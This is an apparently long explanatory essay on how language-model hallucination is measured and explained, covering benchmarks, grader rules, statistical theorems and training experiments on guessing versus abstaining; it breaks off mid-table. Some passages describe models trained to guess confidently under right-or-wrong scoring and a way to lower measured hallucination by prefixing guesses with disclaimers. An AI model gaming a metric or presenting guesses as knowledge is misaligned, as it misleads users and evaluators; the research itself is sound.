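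These figures are best used to compare models on the same questions, or to test one model before and after a change. They don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in everyday use, because the test's designers chose questions that only an expert would be likely to answer and removed the ones that most models got right. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

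### Documents, long answers and conversations

A test of faithfulness gives the model the source to work from. Vectara, a software company, keeps a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. Rates on this leaderboard are much lower. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that in October 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, second only to a specialised model at 0.6%. The Decoder reports that that model's successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience.

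These are different models, but most of the gap must come from the tests. A summariser has everything it needs in its input, while AA-Omniscience tests obscure facts without providing any source material. The denominators also differ, since Vectara divides by all the summaries and Artificial Analysis divides only by the questions the model did not answer correctly. A buyer who saw both numbers labelled "hallucination rate" could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either.

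A model can also be faithful by saying very little. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test, in which models answer a user's request from a long document, therefore rejects responses that do not properly address the request, even if they are faithful.

Long answers are harder to grade because one answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. The tester has to decide how many false claims make the whole answer a failure. Harvey LAB-AA, a test by Artificial Analysis, has 120 private legal tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, judges check each document an agent produces against the task's source files, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. This rule makes sense for legal work, where one false statement can ruin a filing. But a long document is more likely to fail than a short one with the same error rate per claim, so the score partly depends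 on length.

HalluHard tests models in conversations of several turns, in fields such as law and medicine, and requires them to cite sources for their claims. It can detect errors that result from earlier errors in the conversation, which a test of single questions cannot.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience in February 2026. But in an informal fact-checking test described in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, it did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It verified only about a quarter of the statements it was given, even fewer than Gemini 3 Pro, the older model it had beaten on AA-Omniscience.

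The Decoder's test was small and preliminary, so its exact result deserves little weight. Both findings could well be true. AA-Omniscience gives credit to a model that recalls a fact or abstains, while a fact-checker has to find and judge evidence, and abstaining leaves the claim unchecked.

Even within Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the top model can depend on the measure. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score (33), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%).

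### Errors in grading

The graders in these tests are usually language models themselves, because marking thousands of answers by hand for every new release is impractical. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. Agreement with people is a sensible standard, but the grades also depend on the grader's instructions, and the AA-Omniscience instructions contain some odd rules.

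One example in the grading instructions asks which version of a software library introduced a feature. The answer key has "1.5.0" and the model's answer is "1.5", which the grader is told to mark as incorrect even though the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". A response that most programmers would accept therefore counts as a hallucination. In other examples, "100.2 million" is correct when the key has "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key has 28, so a grader that follows the examples closely has no consistent rule to apply.

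Hedged answers raise a different problem. In another example, the model says it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet. Under the instructions, the response counts as not attempted, which is defensible because the model expressed doubt. But the same rule would presumably apply if the model had offered two wrong names after the same disclaimer. A developer could then lower a model's measured hallucination rate by training it to put a disclaimer before its guesses, even though users would still read the wrong names.

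Small grading errors matter most for the models with the lowest hallucination rates. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 4%, which means it is marked wrong on 1.6% of questions. If the grader wrongly fails one correct answer in 100, those errors account for about 0.6 of the 1.6 points, more than a third of the apparent hallucinations. The same grading errors would make little difference to the result for Gemini 3 Pro, which was wrong on 41% of the questions. Someone should check the wrong answers by hand before reading much into the difference between a rate of 4% and one of 2%.

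Changing the grader can also change the scores of unchanged models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that it had replaced its AA-Omniscience grader, by then Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7. That index combines several tests, some of which also got a new grader, so the effect on hallucination rates alone is unclear. An earlier grader change may explain why Gemini 3 Pro's published accuracy rose from 53% in November 2025 to 56% by April 2026.

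### Contaminated questions

A test of knowledge loses its value if its questions and answers get into a model's training data. This contamination can happen by accident, because training corpora include much of the public web. The model then correctly answers questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong, so it looks more knowledgeable and reliable than it will be on new questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of SimpleQA Verified, suspects contamination in Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

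Artificial Analysis tries to prevent contamination by publishing only a sample of its questions. It can also check for contamination by comparing models' scores on the public and private questions. When it launched version 1.1, the net scores of 86 models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Since the company had dropped the questions it published with version 1, the close match mainly shows that the new public sample is representative. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be the most likely explanation.

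### Instructions that forbid abstention

The wording of a prompt can determine how often a model abstains, and therefore its hallucination rate. When Epoch AI gave models the SimpleQA Verified questions on their own, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Haiku 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 18% on accuracy, even if it was capable of answering more of the questions correctly.

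Epoch AI wanted to measure knowledge, so on 27 August 2026 it began adding an instruction to guess. It tried nine wordings on 12 models and chose one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and states that there is no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew the older scores and now reports plain accuracy.

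This is a reasonable way to compare what models know, because cautious models no longer lose points for abstaining. But the new scores contain almost no information about hallucination. When a model hardly ever abstains, w / (w + a) is close to 100%, regardless of how often the model would abstain if a user left it free to do so. The wrong answers are also guesses that the tester asked for, so it would be unfair to count them as false claims to knowledge.

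## Testing whether pretraining explains the false answers

Pretraining is the first place to look for the origin of a false answer. The web contains plenty of falsehoods, and a model trained on it learns to reproduce them. But cleaning the corpus would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a base model trained only on true text will produce falsehoods if it fits the text in the way pretraining encourages.

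The proof is limited to models that fit the distribution of true text well from a finite sample, because some other models never err. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that recites documents from an error-free corpus. Both are poor models of language, since they give almost no probability to true text they have not seen. A model that matched the distribution of true text exactly would also make no errors, but learning that distribution would take an impractical amount of data.

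### Generating true statements and recognising them

The argument compares generating true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The training text is a sample from a distribution p, which assigns zero probability to errors. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ assigns to E.

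In the recognition task, called Is-It-Valid, a coin flip decides whether the classifier sees a true statement drawn from p or an error picked at random from E. A language model can do this without further training. It labels a statement valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of statements it labels wrongly, then for any model

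err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability under p.

The proof handles the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. Each error above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv but more than 1/|E| to err, so it counts at least twice as much in generation as in recognition.

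The other mistakes are true statements at or below the threshold. Suppose they make up 30% of the training distribution. The model's total probability at or below the threshold must then be within δ of 30%. True statements can account for only a small part of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

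The bound can be very tight, for example when a person's birthday is missing from the training sample. If we ignore abstention, one date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, and therefore labels every date invalid. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is the same to two decimal places.

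### Why ordinary training keeps δ small

The bound would be of little use if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining because a model with a large δ could easily lower its loss. If the probability of every statement above the threshold is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ.

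For example, suppose the model gives these statements a total probability of 0.6, but their probability under the training distribution is only 0.5. Then δ is 0.1, and setting s slightly below 1 would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end training with δ close to zero. The argument doesn't depend on the Transformer design or on predicting one word at a time.

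A small δ is a weak requirement because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability meets it without distinguishing true statements from false ones. A large δ does not make a model accurate. In the birthday example, a model that gives one wrong date a probability of 1 has a δ of 1, and so does a model that always abstains. The bound allows an error rate of zero for both, but only the abstaining model has an error rate of zero.

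This is also why the theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished assistant. Later training can break calibration, and Kalai and colleagues think it should, because a model that doesn't hallucinate must be poorly calibrated in this sense. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% is therefore not evidence against the theory.

### The singleton rate

The general bound depends on err_iiv, which is hard to estimate for a whole corpus. For facts that follow no pattern, a simpler measure, the singleton rate (sr), can replace err_iiv. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

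The idea comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the records. The Good-Turing method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. This is because, if one of the 1,000 records were removed at random, there would be a 200 in 1,000 chance that its species was missing from the other 999. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once in a corpus indicates how many facts do not appear in it.

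Kalai and Vempala first applied this to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues adds prompts and abstention. It assumes that each question has a single right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text is always true, though it may sometimes contain an abstention instead of an answer to any given question, and that the questions the model is asked follow the same distribution as those in training.

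Since the training data contain no information about a question they never answer, the proof can treat the answer as if someone picked it after training had finished. No learning method can beat chance on such a question. With N training examples, and a probability of at least 99%, any method gives

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample. There is also an efficient, perfectly calibrated method whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, again with 99% probability. The table applies both formulas to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

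| Training examples | Allowance for bad luck | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for the calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | Below zero, so no constraint | 32.9% |

In Kalai and colleagues' summary of the theorem, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary is fair for a very large corpus, but an investigator who trains a small model on 10,000 examples can't use the lower bound.

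The summary is also easy to misread. The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 give the birthdays of 20 different people, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model gets the singletons wrong. The calibrated method in the upper bound memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and makes errors only about people it has never seen.

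Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus helps less than one might hope. A calibrated model abstains on a question at the rate that abstentions occur for it in the training distribution, not whenever it lacks the answer. Obituaries state a birth date and almost never say that the date is unknown, so a model that fits them well will also state a birth date for a person it has never encountered.

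### Tests on small models

Outsiders can't count the singletons in a commercial corpus, so researchers have tested the theory on models they trained themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records appeared. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

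That is half the slope one might expect from the singleton rate alone. The bound allows this because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. But it means the singleton rate does not predict the hallucination rate by itself, and Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with model type, model size and data. They tested the direction of the effect but not the formula itself.

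They also tested calibration separately, by making models overconfident about a few facts. They fine-tuned a small language model, T5-Small, on 10,000 invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, and in the last third of training repeated 5% of the texts ten times. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, though it would have kept improving without the repetition. Repeating texts doesn't make unseen facts rarer, so under the theory the drop in hallucination comes from miscalibration.

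The result was less consistent in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating texts late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. The theorem doesn't explain why the timing would matter. The models were also small and learned the biographies in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and the paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theory it tests. The experiments are good evidence that rare facts and calibration both affect hallucination, but weak evidence about how much of it these two factors explain in a model like DeepSeek-V3.

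In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied when false answers appear during training. They trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current location. They never repeated a biography and tested the model on new wordings, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

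The model learned in three phases. It very quickly picked up general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that knew these statistics but nothing about any individual. Finally, it began to associate particular people with their details. The length of the flat phase was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

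The model's attention patterns were still changing during the flat phase. Zucchet and colleagues saved these patterns at various points and imposed them on a new model throughout its training. The new model skipped the flat phase entirely when the patterns came from after that phase. It seems a model must first learn to direct attention to a person's name before it can store facts about that person efficiently. Including some people in the training data more often than others shortened the flat phase but slowed the learning of facts about the rest.

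In the flat phase, the model's predictions for people outside its training data matched the general statistics. Once it started learning about individuals in the data, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people outside it, though with less confidence than for those it had trained on.

This goes beyond what the theorem requires. A calibrated model with no information would usually name a different date each time, but the model in this experiment favoured particular wrong answers. A model that lacks a fact can therefore give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so an investigator can't infer from a consistent error that the model learned it from a false text.

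### When unseen facts are partly predictable

The assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern fits birthdays better than it fits most facts. The original version of the theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, and assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under these assumptions, almost everything new that a model produces would be false, and no learning method could make scientific discoveries.

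In science, existing data make many hypotheses plausible without settling whether they are true. If each has a 20% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make about one discovery for every four false statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct discoveries. Repeating facts to reduce hallucination, as Miao and Kearns suggest, might therefore also make a model less useful for research.

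*Innovation* (2026) examines a different assumption, that unseen facts all have the same expected probability. The paper points out that without it, Kalai and Vempala's 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. But the assumption is doubtful for real text, where a minor politician's birthday is far more likely to appear than a private citizen's. The paper derives more lower bounds to complement the 2023 one.

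### Telling the statistical causes apart

Besides missing facts, Kalai and colleagues list poor models, false training text and distribution shift as causes of errors in base models. Distribution shift means that a prompt differs greatly from the training data.

A poor model either cannot represent the pattern or can but fits it badly. Old trigram models, for example, predicted each word from the previous two, so they would continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", a trigram model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A modern example is a model that miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

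Invented references are probably another example. Authors list their papers on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few titles should be singletons, but models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, the singleton theorem does not explain one of the best-documented kinds of hallucination.

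Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) challenge the missing-fact account in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

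GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Adding more text to the corpus would be the wrong fix for these facts.

The result is important, but it doesn't show that missing facts are rare in general. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, so a model may be less likely to learn a birthday printed only in one local obituary. The standard for recall was also strict, since a model had to give mostly correct answers to all four questions. The theorem is consistent with the finding if failed recall counts as a fault of the model, but then the theorem explains less.

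The table gives a test for each cause. The retraining tests are realistic only for small models, or for someone with a developer's resources.

| Suspected cause | Example | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Kalai's birthday | Add the fact to the corpus many times, in varied wording, and retrain | The answer becomes right, while better models trained on the old corpus still guess |
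| Failed recall | The band that first played at the Boardwalk club | Supply the passage that leads up to the fact, without the answer | The model completes the passage correctly but fails the bare question |
| Poor model | The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK | Keep the training data and change the model, or have it work step by step | The answer becomes right without any new facts |
| False training text | The belief that people use a tenth of their brains | Remove or correct the false texts and retrain | The repeated error disappears |
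| Distribution shift | Whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier | Ask for the same information in a form common in training text | The model answers the familiar form correctly |

More than one of these tests can be positive for the same error. Written reasoning helps with both letter counting and failed recall, but the two are easy to separate because the letter-counting prompt already contains everything the model needs. Distribution shift is harder to isolate. Kalai and colleagues think it could contribute to the letter-counting error, but they give more weight to the explanation that the model is poor, because DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly, presumably after similar training.

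Some questions are hard for any program. For example, nobody expects a model to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, however good its training data. The only honest response is to abstain, so a confident answer shows that the model failed to abstain.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several theorems seem to show that no repair can succeed completely, but they prove different things. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue from computability theory. They represent the truth as a function that gives the right output for every input, and count any other output as a hallucination. They list all the models in some family and all possible inputs, then define the truth so that the right output for the nth input differs from the outputs that the first n models give for it. The nth model is therefore wrong on every input from the nth onwards,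 so every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is valid, but it relies on a ground truth constructed to make the models wrong, and it doesn't show how often they would be wrong on questions people ask. It also counts abstention as an error. Kalai and colleagues respond with their database-and-calculator system, which avoids hallucination by abstaining. Xu and colleagues therefore prove that failing to give the right answer is inevitable, which is much less surprising than if hallucination were.

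In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki and colleagues accept that errors on an infinite set of inputs cannot be eliminated, but argue in reply that the probability of meeting one matters more than the number. Although the possible questions are infinite, a finite set of them accounts for nearly all the probability. With enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the chance of a hallucination can therefore be made as small as one likes. The result shows that such data and such an algorithm exist, but not that anyone could realistically assemble them. It is compatible with the singleton theorem, because a corpus that covered nearly every question many times would have a singleton rate close to zero.

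Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas study a trade-off between breadth and consistency in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). Their generator sees only valid examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, the result is that for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

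For example, suppose the valid statements are whole numbers, and the rule is either "all whole numbers" or "all whole numbers from −k upwards", for some unknown k. A generator has seen many numbers, none below −5. It can safely keep producing large positive numbers forever, but if it produces −6, it may be wrong. If it never goes below the lowest number it has seen, and the rule is "all whole numbers", it will always miss part of the range. More valid examples can't show which rule is true, because the lowest number so far could always be the limit.

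*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this line of work by proving a strict hierarchy of achievable hallucination rates. For the hardest collection of languages in the hierarchy, an adversary facing any algorithm can choose the language and the order of examples so that the algorithm never produces a correct string. Such collections are artificial, and the theorem does not show where English would fall.

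A model that abstains gives up breadth, so abstention is consistent with the trade-off. Giving up some breadth is often worthwhile. A chatbot loses very little by declining to guess birthdays, though it would be useless if it declined every difficult question. The trade-off also depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on an algorithm that can ask a human or other checker whether a statement is valid. This algorithm needs only a reasonable amount of data to minimise hallucination, but it may need an impractical amount of computation.

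Hallucination is close to inevitable for a calibrated base model asked about facts its corpus does not cover, if those facts follow no pattern and the training text rarely includes admissions of not knowing. This does not make it inevitable for every system that uses a language model.

### What there is to trace

If DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong because the right date was missing from its corpus, there is no document about that birthday to find. Many documents giving other people's birthdays would have shaped the answer, because they trained the model to produce a date next. Each of them has little effect on its own. In a corpus of N examples, changing one example changes the Good-Turing estimate by at most 2/N, which is two parts in 100 million when N is 100 million.

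The theorem doesn't trace the errors to particular weights either. It considers only the probabilities a model assigns, not how the model computes them, so it holds for any arrangement of weights that produces the same probabilities. Someone could alter a few weights to correct Kalai's birthday, but the expected error rate on the other missing birthdays would stay the same unless the change also affected calibration. On this account, the cause is a property of the whole data distribution together with the training objective, rather than of any single text or weight.

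Even for birthdays, the account explains why the model should be expected to produce some wrong date, but not why it produced 15 June. If the model favoured particular dates for strangers, as the one in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment favoured particular details, something in its data or weights caused this and could in principle be found. The account also covers only the base model, and DeepSeek had trained the model further before anyone asked it the question. An investigator has a better chance of tracing an error that comes from false training text, because the corpus then contains a specific statement to look for.

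## Testing whether later training taught the model to guess

Later training could have stopped DeepSeek's model from guessing birthdays it had never learned. It may have failed to teach the model to abstain, or it may have made the guessing worse.

The basic test is to ask the base model and the finished model the same questions and compare their accuracy, abstention and calibration. If the finished model abstains less but is about as accurate, later training probably taught it to guess. If both models guess equally often, later training only failed to fix the guessing. A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so testers usually put a few worked examples in its prompt. If none of them contains an "I don't know", the base model will hardly ever abstain, which can skew the comparison.

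OpenAI measured calibration in this way for GPT-4 in 2023, using multiple-choice questions. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. GPT-4's error was 0.007 before reinforcement learning, meaning its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. Afterwards the error was 0.074, or about seven percentage points. This result is now mainly of historical interest. The test also did not measure abstention, since the only possible answers were A, B, C and D.

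In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs. One version earned reward only for right answers, while the other also earned reward for stating its confidence accurately. They then tested the base model and both trained versions on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

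| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on right answers alone made calibration worse on the question sets other than HotpotQA and hardly changed accuracy. The calibration errors are almost exactly what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time, since its error would then be 0.37 at 63% accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9%. On HotpotQA, the error fell only because more answers were right.

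The base model was also badly calibrated, which seems to conflict with the GPT-4 result. But OpenAI took GPT-4's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, while Damani and colleagues had Qwen write its confidence as a number. A base model may be well calibrated by the first measure but not the second, so an investigator should use the same measure before and after training.

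### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Post-training usually starts with example answers written by people or by other models. Some of these answers contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining, and training on them might teach it to produce details it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether later training teaches a model to guess, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which facts it had already learned, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

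The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised all of them, and its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8% when half of the training facts were unknown. Because the model answered every question, this drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in false answers.

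The damage was far greater when all the training facts were unknown to the model. Accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably got right was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to unrelated subjects. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are could cause errors about who founded a company. All the facts in the training data were true, so searching it for a false statement that caused the errors would turn up nothing.

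In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that when a model is trained on questions it cannot answer from what it has already learned, it can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions tend to have. It later gives that sort of answer to other unfamiliar questions. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions arranged so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C.

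They also ran a version with trivia questions, replacing the answers to the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, abstention no longer depended on familiarity. The labels therefore have to go on questions that this particular model cannot answer, which means testing the model first.

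Gekhman and colleagues tried the same repair on the data set in which half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. With the repair, longer training did not lower the accuracy of the answers the model gave. The study used only one model and short answers, so these effects may differ in size in a modern chatbot.

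Another process may contribute. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the names in those facts' answers, even in irrelevant contexts. An investigator with access to the fine-tuning data could check whether the false answers repeat names from it. If the false answers only have the right form, as "15-06" does, the explanation from Kang and colleagues fits better.

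### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In reinforcement learning, the scoring procedure determines which answers become more likely. Suppose it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" gets zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about which answer is correct.

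They propose stating a confidence target t and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model's confidence, p, exceeds the target, t.

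For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds, but Kalai and colleagues give the correct figure in their 2026 version. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. On average, an answer with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses 2.99. Awarding 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because the two scales differ only in their zero point and units.

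Kang and colleagues tested whether models learn to guess when the scoring rewards it. They trained models by reinforcement learning with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version, abstaining also scored −3, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. In the other, abstaining scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only above 60% confidence, and the model increasingly abstained. Because the two versions differed only in the score for abstaining, this is some of the cleanest evidence that scoring can cause guessing.

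Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, explain how right-or-wrong scoring discourages abstention in GRPO, a common training method. GRPO samples several answers to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both the same reward, so training doesn't favour the abstention. If another question's group contains a right answer and an abstention, training makes the abstention less likely. This scoring can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely, and in their experiment the abstention rate quickly fell to almost zero. If abstaining instead scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, the abstention in the first group becomes more likely.

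### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where the reward usually depends on whether the answer is right or wrong. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The rate for o1, an earlier reasoning model, was 16%.

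OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more right and more wrong ones, and said it needed more research to find the cause. The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because these models differ in other ways. For example, o4-mini is smaller and probably holds fewer facts.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Before and after this training, they tested the models on problems with no answer. One such problem was about the average of a set of numbers but left out how many numbers there were. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. All four models refused less often after the training.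 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable problems fell from 30% to 8%.

Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding refusal on those mostly reversed the effect. The same model then refused 85% of that set. Its accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by between 0 and 7 percentage points, depending on the test. The smallest of the four models hardly changed when a tenth of its training problems were unanswerable, and needed about a third.

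Shi and colleagues also found that refusal carried over to factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?". Qwen2.5-7B went from refusing 1% of these to refusing 94%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but every question in that factual set was unanswerable, so a model that refused all factual questions would have scored 100%. The answerable questions in their tests were all mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model could tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones or simply refused both.

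Later models show that reasoning training need not have this effect. OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5 on questions about charts after removing the charts. o3 answered confidently 87% of the time, and GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, did so 9% of the time. Because the charts were missing, extra knowledge can't explain the difference.

### Training a model to abstain

If scoring can train a model to guess, better scoring should be able to train it to abstain. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared it with a version that also got −1 for abstaining. They trained both on one question set, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives each result as a share of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

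| Documents supplied | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None beyond the released model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
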